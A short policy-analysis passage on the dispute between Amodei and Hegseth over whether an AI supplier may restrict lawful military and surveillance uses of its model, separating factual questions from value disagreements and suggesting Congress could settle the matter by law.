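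Parts of this disagreement are about facts. Researchers could test whether a supplier's restrictions make a model fail at lawful military tasks by giving the same tasks to restricted and unrestricted versions. They could also study whether a state project would lose its best staff. The safety records of older technologies already give some reason to doubt that state ownership alone would prevent accidents. It is harder to predict whether China would speed up in response or a future president would abuse the system, but these are factual questions too.

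Better evidence would not settle the whole dispute between Amodei and Hegseth. Even if everyone agreed that a model was accurate enough to monitor the whole population and that doing so was legal, Amodei could still object that the monitoring threatened democracy, and Hegseth could still reply that an elected government should decide. They would still disagree about whether a private company may withhold a lawful tool from the state and how much privacy is worth giving up for security.

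Congress could make that conflict less common by passing a law that specifies which kinds of AI surveillance and autonomous weapons are allowed. OpenAI says it supports legislation on the riskiest military uses. Under a strict law, "all lawful uses" would exclude much of what worries Anthropic, whoever owned the model.
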